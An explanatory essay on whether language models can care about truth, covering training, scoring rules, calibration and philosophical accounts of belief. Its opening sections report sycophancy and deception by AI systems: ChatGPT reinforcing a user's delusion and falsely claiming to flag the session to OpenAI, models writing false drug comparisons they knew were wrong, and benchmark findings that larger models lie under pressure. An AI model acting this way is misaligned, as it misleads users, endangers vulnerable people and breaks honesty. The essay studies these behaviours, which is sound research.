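# What it would mean for a trained model to care about truth

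## How language models are trained and how accuracy is scored

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Its developers run a training process that grades the program's output and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the grades. They do not write the model's answers, or the rules for producing them, by hand. Some of the grading depends on how well the model's probabilities match what happened, and some on whether people approve of the answer. Philosophers and researchers disagree about whether either kind of grading can give a model something like a concern for accuracy.

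In May 2025 Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, came to believe that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could take down the internet. He reached this view over 300 hours of conversation with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. He had doubts and asked for a reality check more than 50 times, but ChatGPT reassured him every time, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. When he finally realized that ChatGPT had been feeding a delusion, it told him another welcome falsehood, that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI and that the session had already triggered several critical flags. ChatGPT had no such ability, but *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company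 whether ChatGPT had gained it.

According to Nolan, OpenAI also confirmed that the chatbot was lying. But a liar knows the truth and says something else, and the transcript alone does not establish that ChatGPT had accurate information about its own reporting tools. Perhaps it did, and training had favoured the comforting sentence anyway. Or perhaps it had been trained on a lot of text about how companies handle complaints, and was wrong about its own capabilities.

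The difference matters because users need different protection in each case. A mistaken model should make the same error regardless of who asks or what answer they hope for, so testing it on neutral questions gives a fair estimate of how often it is wrong, and better data or a search tool may fix the problem. If the model had the right answer and gave another, neutral questions will not reveal the problem, because the errors will cluster where users have a stake in the answer. In that case, a model with more knowledge may be no safer.

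Researchers can sometimes show that a model had the knowledge it failed to use. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used 50 drugs whose brand and generic names five models could match almost perfectly. They then asked for text that made sense only if the two names meant different drugs, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. When the prompt told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the relevant facts, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused and gave the right reason in 47 of the 50 cases. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current models, but ignorance is a poor explanation for the compliance because the models could match the names.

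Other designs leave more doubt about what the model accepts as true. *BrokenMath* (2025) is a benchmark in which a user asks the model to prove false theorems, which the model may sincerely accept. As a check, the paper reports that when Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, was asked to prove the opposite statement instead, it tried to do so in 97.7% of cases. The paper presents this as clear evidence of sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user at the expense of accuracy. But the result would be equally likely if the model had no view about either statement and simply followed instructions. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) uses a stricter filter, keeping only facts on which a small model, asked plainly, accepts the true statement and rejects the false one.

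Even a model that passes such a filter may have changed its answer for a reason other than pleasing someone. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) took questions that four frontier models answered correctly and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models often moved toward the wrong answer when the user made the claim, but far more often when an apparently credible outside source made it. Telling a model that only a private factual grader would see its answer made little difference. Much of the deference therefore seems to come from giving unsupported testimony too much weight. But a habit learned from approval-based training might persist without an audience, so the result is better evidence of what the models respond to than of where the tendency came from. A model that resists the user is also not necessarily better at judging which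 claims to accept. Claude Opus 5 followed the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, but it also accepted a more credible source much less often, at 27% against 98%.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and is by far the largest stage. The developers gather an immense body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program scores the model on the probability it gave to the token that people actually wrote next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that is fluent and broadly informed but not yet adapted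 to any task, such as answering questions.

Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of grading on a much smaller set of example answers. The grade depends on the probability the model assigns to each example answer. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes the effect of fine-tuning as eliciting and formatting abilities that the base model already has.

The remaining stages use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Approval-based fine-tuning bases the reward on human preferences, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure. People compare answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons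 to score any new answer, and the language model is then trained to increase that score. The method suits qualities such as politeness or tone, for which nobody can write down a single correct response. The score is a prediction of how much an answer would appeal to the people who made the comparisons.

A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as whether a proof is valid or whether code passes its tests. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses the result of the check as the reward. The developers of Mellum 2 chose it over RLHF because every prompt in their training set allowed an unambiguous check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a separate reward model would have added noise that could dominate the training signal. In its basic form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards doesn't take into account how confident the model was.

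A finished chatbot often shows the effects of several of these stages. If it says something pleasing but false, an observer cannot tell from that statement alone which stage is responsible.

### Credence, accuracy, calibration and honesty

A credence is a degree of confidence in a statement, from 0 to 1. Someone who is 70% sure that they switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 that they did. A credence is more accurate the closer it is to the statement's truth value, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. If the gas is off, 0.7 is more accurate than 0.5, and 0.9 is more accurate still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes the ideal credences as those of an omniscient being, and some philosophers hold that belief aims at this ideal. Machine-learning papers often use "accuracy" for the share of answers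 a model gets right, a coarser measure that ignores confidence.

It is not obvious which number to treat as a language model's credence. One candidate is the probability the network assigns to an answer's tokens. Another is the figure it writes when someone asks how sure it is. Users also infer confidence from hedges and refusals. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that these signals can disagree. For example, a model's token probabilities may match the facts well while its written percentages do not, or the reverse. Anyone who reports a model's credence therefore has to specify how they got it.

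Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often claims are true. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the claims they give a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing very little. Suppose 140 of 200 claims are true. Forecaster A gives every claim 0.7 and is perfectly calibrated, but doesn't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Forecaster B gives 0.9 to 150 of the claims, of which 135 are true, and 0.1 to the other 50, of which 5 are true. B is also perfectly calibrated but is far more useful.

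An honest speaker asserts what their credences support, but can still be wrong. If a model has a credence of 0.95 that Sydney is the capital of Australia and answers "Sydney", it is honest but mistaken. If it has a credence of 0.95 that the capital is Canberra but answers "Sydney" to please a user who has bet on that answer, its credence is accurate but its answer is dishonest.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of this distinction in *The MASK Benchmark*. They asked a model about a fact several times in neutral terms, took a consistent answer as its belief, and compared that belief with what the model wrote when the prompt gave it a reason to lie. Across 27 models, all from early 2025 or before, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The result depends on two assumptions.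 The first is that the scenarios give the model an intent to mislead, which is part of the paper's definition of lying but was not measured in the model. The second is that a consistent neutral answer reflects belief, though a model that habitually gives popular answers would also be consistent.

### Scoring rules

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a stated probability once the outcome is in. Let r be the probability that a forecaster reports for a statement, and let v be its truth value, 1 or 0. Written as losses, so that lower is better, the two rules that matter most are:

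- Brier score: (r − v)²
- Log loss: −ln r if the statement is true, and −ln(1 − r) if it is false

Reporting a probability of 0.9 for a true statement gives a penalty of 0.01 under the Brier score and 0.11 under log loss. If the statement is false, the penalties are 0.81 and 2.30. The Brier penalty for a single statement is at most 1, but log loss has no upper limit, and reporting a probability of 1 for a false statement gives an infinite penalty.

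Now take a forecaster whose own credence is p. Before the outcome is in, the loss they expect from reporting r is p times the loss if the statement is true, plus (1 − p) times the loss if it is false. A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every p from 0 to 1, this expected loss is lowest at r = p and nowhere else. Under such a rule a forecaster who wants the best expected score has to report their actual credence, because shading it in either direction makes the expected score worse. (Many texts, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy among them, flip the sign and speak of the highest expected score.)

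Suppose the credence in a claim is 0.7. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Reporting 0.5 raises the expected loss to 0.25, and reporting 1 raises it to 0.30. Absolute distance, |r − v|, which may seem an equally natural measure of closeness to the truth, rewards exaggeration. Its expected loss is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r = 0.7 − 0.4r, which falls from 0.42 at r = 0.7 to 0.30 at r = 1. Under this measure, anyone with a credence above one half minimizes expected loss by reporting 1, and anyone with a credence below one half does so by reporting 0.

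Expected losses for a forecaster whose credence is 0.7:

| Reported probability | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The proof that the Brier score is strictly proper takes three lines. For a credence p and a report r, the expected loss is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²
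= r² − 2pr + p
= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The report r does not affect the term p(1 − p). The term (r − p)² is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the single best one. When p = 0.7, the fixed term p(1 − p) is 0.21, as in the example.

Log loss is also strictly proper. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, the expected loss is −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope with respect to r is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the minimum is again only at r = p. When p is 0 or 1, the expected loss reaches its minimum of zero only at r = p.

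A proper scoring rule rewards sincere reporting, but a sincerely reported credence can still be inaccurate. Someone who sincerely gives 0.7 to a false statement has a Brier loss of 0.49. A second reading of the same algebra matters more for training, where the model may have no prior credence to report. If some kind of claim is true in the data with frequency p, then p is the single number that minimises the average loss over those claims. Training that lowers the average loss therefore pushes the model's output toward the frequencies in the data, whether or not anything inside the model counts as a credence.

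Strictly proper scoring rules also reward a forecaster for separating true claims from false ones, which a calibration measure alone may not do. Forecaster A, who said 0.7 to everything, has an average Brier loss of 0.21, and forecaster B has 0.09. Both have a calibration error of zero, so the gap of 0.12 comes entirely from B's success in separating the claims. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can push expected calibration error, the most common calibration statistic, toward zero by always giving its overall success rate as its confidence.

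Pretraining minimises log loss, which engineers usually call cross-entropy. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) writes the objective as the sum, over the tokens of a passage, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token given those before it. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, explain the practical reason for using log loss instead of the Brier score. Log loss needs only the probability of the text that occurred, whereas a Brier score for a whole passage would also need the probability of every other possible passage, and the number of possible passages grows exponentially with length. Log loss is convenient rather than necessary, since they avoided this problem by applying the Brier score one token at a time and used it to fine-tune models of 7 and 13 billion weights.

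Pretraining scores the probability a model assigns to the next token. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Australia is" and assigns 0.8 to "Canberra" and 0.05 to "Sydney". The loss on the next token is 0.22 if the passage continues with "Canberra", and 3.00 if the writer mistakenly wrote "Sydney". How much a model needs accurate credences about Australia to achieve a low loss depends on how the text people write relates to the facts.

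## What would count as caring about truth

Someone who claims that a model cares about truth might mean any of four things, each of which credits the model with more than the last:

- Its outputs are mostly true.
- It tracks truth. It has internal states that vary with whether statements are true, and it uses them.
- Its internal states have the function of being true, so a false one is faulty in the way that a heart is faulty if it doesn't pump.
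- It treats accuracy as an end. It seeks accurate credences even when it gains nothing else by having them.

A system can satisfy one of the more demanding claims without satisfying the others. For example, a broken thermometer still has the function of giving the right temperature. An astronomer in the second century could have done everything possible to describe the heavens accurately and still have taught that the sun goes round the earth.

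A thermometer, an investor and a scientist satisfy different combinations:

| | Mostly true outputs | Tracks truth | States with the function of being true | Accuracy as an end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Yes, while it works | In part | Yes, in a thin sense | No |
| Investor | Not reliably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Scientist | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The thermometer only partly tracks truth because nothing in it uses the height of the mercury. A thermostat does use its reading, to switch the boiler on when the temperature reads low. In both devices the reading has the function of being accurate, because the makers built them for that and would replace one that read five degrees too high. But a thermometer hanging above a radiator does nothing to find out how warm the rest of the room is.

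The investor buys and sells shares to make money. Her beliefs about companies follow the evidence and guide her trades, but she might praise a bad company while trying to sell her stake in it. She pays for accuracy only when it is worth the price. Suppose she is 70% sure that a company will meet its sales target, and will buy the shares as long as she is more than 50% sure. A report that could move her confidence only as far as 60% or 80% wouldn't change her decision, so she has no reason to pay for it.

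The scientist would want to read the report anyway. After retiring, she would rerun the analysis behind her best-known result, even though doing so could only hurt her reputation. Real scientists also want jobs and prizes, and many people are like the scientist about some questions and like the investor about others. The two behave much alike when accuracy benefits them, so a benchmark that rewards right answers will not distinguish them.

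### Whether a model's internal states aim at truth

Most of the philosophical argument is about the function of being true, because many philosophers think having this function is what makes a state a belief. Bernard Williams coined the phrase "belief aims at truth" in 1973, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* describes the debate that followed. Unlike imagining that snow is black, believing it is a mistake. It is also hard or impossible to believe something just by deciding to, though people can imagine whatever they like.

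Philosophers explain this aim in different ways. Some take it to be a purpose of the believer, or a function of the believer's cognitive system. On this view, believing is like hiding something, which counts as hiding only if the person intends others not to find it. Others take the aim to be a norm, so that believing is like moving a bishop, which counts as a chess move only because the rules of chess apply to it. Still others doubt that belief aims at truth in any substantial sense, and think that believing a statement is just accepting it or being ready to act on it.

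Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask whether anything inside a language model meets the standard for belief. They reject the quick argument that models know a lot and must therefore believe a lot. A person can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, but the snow doesn't know anything. They then grant that a model's internal states represent the world, and reason as follows:

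1. Different kinds of representation have different standards of correctness, and the standard for belief is truth. If a cook falsely believes that he is the head chef, the belief may make him more confident in the kitchen, but it is still defective.
2. Pretraining adjusts a base model so that its probabilities match how text continues. The model's internal states are correct to the extent that they help with this.
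3. The same applies if the model builds a picture of the world in order to predict text. If a false but simpler picture gave better predictions, it would be doing its job.
4. Truth is therefore not the standard of correctness for any state of a base model, so none of those states is a belief.

The conclusion covers only models that have learned nothing except how text continues, and Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways a model could come to have beliefs. Developers could fine-tune it with human feedback that rewards truthfulness, connect it to a camera so that its states respond to what is in front of it, or pretrain it on text they selected for being true. Text that merely happened to be true would not be enough, because the argument concerns the function of the model's internal states, and a state does not acquire a function by chance.

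Inferring the standard for each internal state from the goal of training is open to challenge, because similar reasoning about human beliefs would count some false beliefs as good ones. Evolution favours reproduction. If a state were judged only by how much it contributed to the final goal of the process that shaped it, a comforting falsehood that led people to have more children would be a perfectly good belief. Hofweber and colleagues clearly don't accept that, since they count the cook's useful belief as defective.

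Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give an account on which the means to a final goal count as well as the goal itself. They draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories on which what a state represents depends on its function. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection favoured these states because they helped toads catch flies, so their function is to detect such objects, even though the toad's genes benefit only through reproduction. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training works similarly. It keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, and if some weights do so by tracking a feature of the world, tracking that feature becomes their function. Goldstein and Levinstein think it doesn't matter that mutations are random while weight adjustments aren't, because both processes establish what counts as working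 normally.

The disagreement is therefore about whether a state can get its function from how it helped, or only from the goal it helped with. The first option seems better, because it also explains why a useful false belief is still defective. But it doesn't imply that base models have beliefs about everything. If a state improved predictions by tracking where a chess piece stands, its function is to be right about the piece, whereas if it improved them by tracking a popular misconception, its function is to match what people write. The number of states of the first kind depends on how often being right helps with prediction. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, take seriously the possibility that models represent whether some sentences are true, because tracking truth is useful in many contexts.

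### When the raters are wrong

Hofweber and colleagues raise a difficulty for their own proposal about human feedback. People who rate answers reward what they believe to be true, so the feedback may connect the model to the raters' beliefs rather than to the truth. The paper leaves this problem for later work.

Suppose raters judge a model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions, and the raters are right about 90 of them. The internal state that controls the answers could vary with either the truth or the raters' beliefs. The raters would approve 90 answers in the first case and all 100 in the second. Training that strengthens whatever leads to approval will therefore favour the state that varies with the raters' beliefs, even though the two states lead to different answers on only 10 questions. If selection determines function, that state's function is to match the raters' beliefs.

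One could answer that the developers' purpose matters too. Hofweber and colleagues already rely on purpose when they require that developers select the pretraining text for its truth. Suppose a factory calibrates its thermometers against a reference instrument that reads one degree high. The thermometers will all read one degree high too, and they will be faulty, because the factory meant them to show the temperature. If raters are like the reference instrument, a model that has absorbed their mistakes has false beliefs, but its states still have the function of being true.

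This answer may save the claim that the model has beliefs, but it makes the claim less useful. Two networks with identical weights could differ in whether they have beliefs, just because their developers had different purposes. And whatever the developers intended, the model will give the same answers as the raters on the 10 questions the raters get wrong, so someone who wants to predict its answers needs to know what training selected for.

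Hofweber and colleagues point out that perception raises a similar problem, since a camera connects a model only to how things look, and the same may be true of human eyes. But acting on a perceptual mistake often exposes it. A person who misjudges the height of a step will trip, whatever anyone believed about it, while a rater who approves a false answer about a medicine may never learn that it was false. Verifiable rewards avoid this problem, but only for questions whose answers a program can check.

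Their conclusion is also too generous because they treat models fine-tuned with human feedback as models fine-tuned for truthfulness. As they say, raters can also reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant. A false answer that is more pleasing in other respects may therefore get a higher total reward than a true one, even when the raters value truth.

### Measuring a model's credences

To say how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues propose a definition that uses the probabilities it gives to possible replies. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?", where p is any statement. Let as(p) be the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" or "indeed", and ds(p) the total probability of replies that dissent. The model's credence is then

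cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to assenting, 0.2 to dissenting and 0.2 to evasive replies, its credence is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. The definition leaves out evasive replies so that a model's reluctance to discuss a topic isn't mistaken for doubt. It also leaves out replies such as "I'm quite sure that p", so that researchers can check separately whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence.

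Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the definition fails for a model that can lie, because it treats the model's replies as sincere. This limitation is serious here because the formula assigns a high credence in the answer "yes" to a model that says it to please the user, as it would to one that is sincerely mistaken.

They argue that once a model aims at truth, its credences should obey the laws of probability. For example, its credences in a statement and in its negation should add up to 1. This requirement doesn't apply to a base model, because the text it learns from is full of contradictions. Inconsistency in a finished chatbot is therefore hard to interpret, since the chatbot might be failing to be coherent or accurately reproducing incoherent text. They suggest pretraining a model on artificial text whose coherence researchers can control. They report that in a companion experiment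 of this kind, the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its data, and they take this as largely favourable evidence that norms of rationality have an effect. But a model that had only learned to match its text would show the same pattern.

### The charge of indifference

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* gives an influential description of a speaker unconcerned with truth. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he explains that liars and bullshitters both pretend to be trying to communicate the truth. Liars hide that they are leading their audience away from what they take to be the facts, while bullshitters, who may say true things, hide that they have little interest in whether their statements are true.

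The blog post takes its title from a paper by Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), who argue that ChatGPT's false statements are bullshit rather than lies or hallucinations. They call speech or text soft bullshit if it comes from a lack of concern for truth, and hard bullshit if it also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about what the speaker is doing. In *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit*, Humphries explains that the difference is whether the speaker has the relevant intentions, and that Frankfurt sometimes seems to mean the soft version. Hicks and colleagues hold that ChatGPT's output is at least soft bullshit, because such programs cannot be concerned with truth and their designers built them to produce text that looks like statements of fact.

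The standard for soft bullshit is easy to meet. If having no attitude to truth is enough for indifference, then everything without a mind is indifferent, including a pocket calculator. ChatGPT may meet this standard, but we can't infer from that how often it is wrong or what would make it wrong more often.

Something that has no attitudes may also be unable to make statements. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that an output needs certain kinds of intention behind it to have a literal meaning, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If that is right, ChatGPT's sentences are neither true nor false, and it cannot lie or bullshit. Even the claim that its outputs are mostly true would have to be about how readers understand them.

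Both difficulties go away if we define indifference by how a system arrives at its answers. A system is then indifferent when it answers a factual question without any part of the process assessing whether the answer is true. A model that only generates likely words would be indifferent. A model would not be indifferent if it looked the answer up in a collection of documents, even if the documents were wrong, or if it passed a question about the distance between two cities to a program that calculates it. On this definition, indifference depends on the design of each system, and developers can reduce it.

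That is useful for developers to know, but checking answers is not the same as caring about them, since the investor checks her sources too. The definition also leaves open whether a model that generates likely words is indifferent to truth. If a network has an internal state that tracks whether a claim is true, and that state affects what it writes, then the network has assessed the claim without a separate checking step. Whether this happens is an empirical question, and pointing out that the model predicts words does not answer it.

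A speaker can track the truth and still bullshit. A politician may know how many hospitals opened last year and still give whatever number sounds good. GPT-4 may have done something similar in the drug-name experiment by Chen and colleagues. In such cases, what the speaker knows has too little influence on what the speaker says. Researchers have since tried to measure a model's indifference to truth by how loosely its statements follow its credences.

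### Whether caring requires a desire

Even if belief aims at truth, a model with beliefs doesn't necessarily care about truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the aim of belief from the value of having true beliefs. The aim is part of what it is to believe something, so everyone who believes anything has it. The investor's beliefs are defective when they are false, just like the scientist's. The two women differ in what they want, which for the investor is money.

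Goldstein and Levinstein consider separately whether models represent the world and whether models have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representation is strong. One of their main examples is Othello-GPT, which researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, classified each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. In principle, the probe might have learned to compute the position from a record of the moves, so the researchers changed the activations that seemed to represent a square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly. Othello-GPT evidently tracks the state of the board and uses it to predict moves, but this gives no reason to think that it wants anything.

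According to a tradition that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, belief and desire are defined in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. If this is right, a system whose behaviour is too disorganized to reveal any goals has no beliefs either, however well its internal states represent the world.

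Some of what models do looks organized enough to describe in terms of wants and beliefs. Coding agents divide a large goal into smaller ones, write and test code, and revise their plans when a test fails, so it is natural to say they want to finish the job and have beliefs about the code. But their goals come from the user's instructions, and many of them begin each session with no memory of the last. Pretraining, fine-tuning, the developer's instructions and the user's request all influence what they do, with no clear ranking among them.

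Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem. Slightly rewording a question can greatly change a model's behavior, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by different means. They consider two replies but don't settle on either.

One reply is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem the same model wrote yesterday. If so, the claim "this model cares about truth" doesn't refer to a single agent. The same model might produce an agent that cares about truth when a conversation starts with a request to check a news story, and one that doesn't when it starts with a request for flattery.

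The other reply is that the model's varied behaviour serves a stable goal, such as pleasing the user. Its answers vary because users want different things, and some of the answers are lies. Such a model has both beliefs and a desire, but it resembles the investor, with approval in place of money. Evidence that a model has stable goals is therefore not by itself evidence that accuracy is one of them.

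Goldstein and Levinstein think the overall question about models' dispositions remains open. But someone deciding whether to rely on a model mainly needs to know whether it will keep looking for the right answer when a different one would be more welcome. A stable disposition to do so would be enough, so the user need not settle whether the model has desires in the full human sense or whether any feeling accompanies the disposition.

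### Valuing truth and wanting the right answer

People can care about accuracy without thinking about truth in general. A doctor may want to know whether one patient has diabetes, whether another's lump is malignant, and so on for each question that comes up. A person who values truth as such has a general desire to be right, and wants to know about the lump because of that desire.

A model could have the doctor's kind of concern without any concept of truth, but this concern can cover some subjects and not others. A model might seek the right answer in mathematics, where a program checked its work during training, and the popular answer in politics, where people judged its work. A general concern for truth would extend to unfamiliar subjects and give the model a reason to find out whether its own methods are reliable.

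A general concern for truth has problems of its own. Someone who wanted as many true beliefs as possible could spend their life memorizing telephone directories, and someone who only wanted to avoid false beliefs could stop asking questions. Most people would probably say the doctor cares about the truth, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a model love truth in general. But if a model seeks the right answer only in certain subjects, the claim that it cares about truth should be limited to those subjects.

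Wanting the right answer is also different from wanting a particular answer. The doctor hopes the lump is harmless, but she wants her credence that it is malignant to be high if it is malignant and low if it isn't. A model that shares the user's hopes may confuse the two.

The doctor may want the right answer only to help the patient. Her motive is more admirable than the investor's, but accuracy is still a means to something else. This makes little difference as long as accurate information helps the patient. But if the patient would be happier not knowing, the doctor has no reason to find out. A model that cared only about users' welfare could go wrong in the same way.

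### What the evidence would have to show

To show that a model treats accuracy as an end, a test would need evidence that the model seeks accuracy, maintains it under pressure, and does both for no further reward.

Seeking accuracy means acting to improve one's credences, and trying something else when that fails. If a search returns nothing useful, the model might try a calculation or ask the user for a missing detail, and if that doesn't work either, it should become less confident. The thermometer fails this condition because it has only one way of responding.

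Users may pressure a model by hoping for a certain answer, and instructions may give it a reason to distort the truth. A model committed to accuracy will change its credence in response to good evidence but not in response to such pressure. Refusing to change its view is therefore not enough, since a model may also resist credible sources, as Claude Opus 5 often did in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues. A dishonest answer also doesn't prove that a model has no interest in being accurate, since a scientist may work hard to discover something and then keep it secret.

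A trained model could meet the requirement that there be no further reward, even though rewards shaped everything it does, because a disposition can outlast the rewards that produced it. Praise from parents and teachers may have made the scientist curious as a child, and she is still curious now that nobody praises her for it. The test is whether the model keeps seeking accuracy when, as far as it can tell, this brings no approval, no better score and no progress on its task.

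Persistence could also be a habit. A model that was usually rewarded for consulting a reference work might keep consulting it when there is no reward. To distinguish this habit from a concern for accuracy, a tester could give the model good evidence that the reference work is wrong about the subject at hand. A model that seeks accuracy should then consult other sources.

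## What epistemic utility theory means by aiming at accuracy

The retired scientist who reruns her analysis wants accurate credences even if they bring her no other benefit. Epistemic utility theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what someone with that goal should believe. It uses the methods of decision theory, which deals with choices such as whether to take an umbrella, but with accuracy as the goal instead of money, comfort or whatever else a person wants.

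Most work in the field assumes veritism, the view that accuracy is the only thing of basic value in a belief. Credences can have other virtues, such as being informative or fitting the evidence. Konek and Levinstein explain in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017) that, under veritism, the norms of rational belief bind us only because following them helps us get accurate credences.

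Nearly all arguments in epistemic utility theory have the same form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A philosopher sets conditions on how to measure the value of a belief, adds a rule of choice from decision theory, and proves that together they imply a norm. For example, suppose an outright belief scores 1 if true and −2 if false, and suspending judgement scores 0. Someone who believes two statements that cannot both be true gets at most 1 − 2 = −1, while someone who suspends judgement on both gets 0. Suspending judgement is better whatever the facts are, so believing both statements is what decision theorists call a dominated option, and a rational person won't choose it.

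### The dominance argument

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument of this kind about credences. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. According to *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017), Joyce argued that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate in every possible case, and that this is never true of coherent credences.

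Suppose someone has credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, which are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1. Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the total Brier loss is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 either way. If both credences were 0.5, the total would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50. The person can work out, without learning anything about the claim, that credences of 0.5 would be more accurate whether or not it is true.

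The same thing happens with any pair that doesn't add up to 1. If the two credences are a and b, changing both by the same amount until they add up to 1 lowers the total Brier loss by (a + b − 1)²/2, whichever statement is true. For 0.6 and 0.6, the reduction is 0.2²/2 = 0.02. It is also 0.02 for 0.9 and 0.3, which become 0.8 and 0.2.

The other half of the argument follows from strict propriety, which means that anyone with coherent credences expects them to score better than any alternative. An alternative that scored better in every possible case would also have a better expected score, so no alternative dominates coherent credences.

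Philosophers already had a practical argument for coherence. Someone who is 60% sure of a claim and 60% sure of its negation should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. She would pay $1.20 for a guaranteed $1. But this only shows that incoherence can lose you money. Joyce wanted to show that incoherence is a fault even in someone who never bets and cares only about the truth.

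This conclusion is limited, because coherent credences can still be very inaccurate. A person who gives 0.1 to a true claim and 0.9 to its negation is coherent but has a total loss of 1.62, far worse than 0.52. People can achieve the coherence part of accuracy by reasoning alone, but the rest requires evidence about the world.

### Which measures of accuracy to allow

Joyce's result depends on how one measures accuracy. Under absolute distance, credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation have a total loss of 0.4 + 0.6 = 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have the same total, so they no longer dominate. Levinstein gives a case in which the dominance reverses. A ball is drawn at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. Whichever ball is drawn, a person with a credence of 1/3 in each colour has a total loss of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, while a person with a credence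 of 0 in each has a loss of 1. The second person is more accurate by this measure, even though the ball must be one of the three colours.

That is a good reason to reject absolute distance. But the argument works only if every acceptable measure is strictly proper, and it is less clear why someone who values only accuracy should accept that. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, argue that she need not. They compare the Brier score, whose exponent is 2, with two rules that differ from it only in the exponent, which is 1.5 in what they call the liberal rule and 3 in the conservative rule. For a credence of x, the loss under the liberal rule is therefore (1 − x)^1.5 if the statement is true and x^1.5 if it is false.

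Both rules give a perfect score to an omniscient person and the worst score to someone who is certain of falsehoods, and both improve the score whenever a credence moves closer to the truth. But neither is strictly proper. If someone knows that the chance of an event is 0.7, her expected loss is lowest at a credence of about 0.84 under the liberal rule and about 0.60 under the conservative one.

Daoust and Côté-Bouchard support their case with examples from education. Some teachers deduct marks for wrong answers and others don't. All of them want right answers, but they differ about whether students should guess. A marking scheme therefore reflects a concern for accuracy plus some attitude to risk. They suggest that perhaps stockbrokers may take risks with their credences, while doctors should be cautious.

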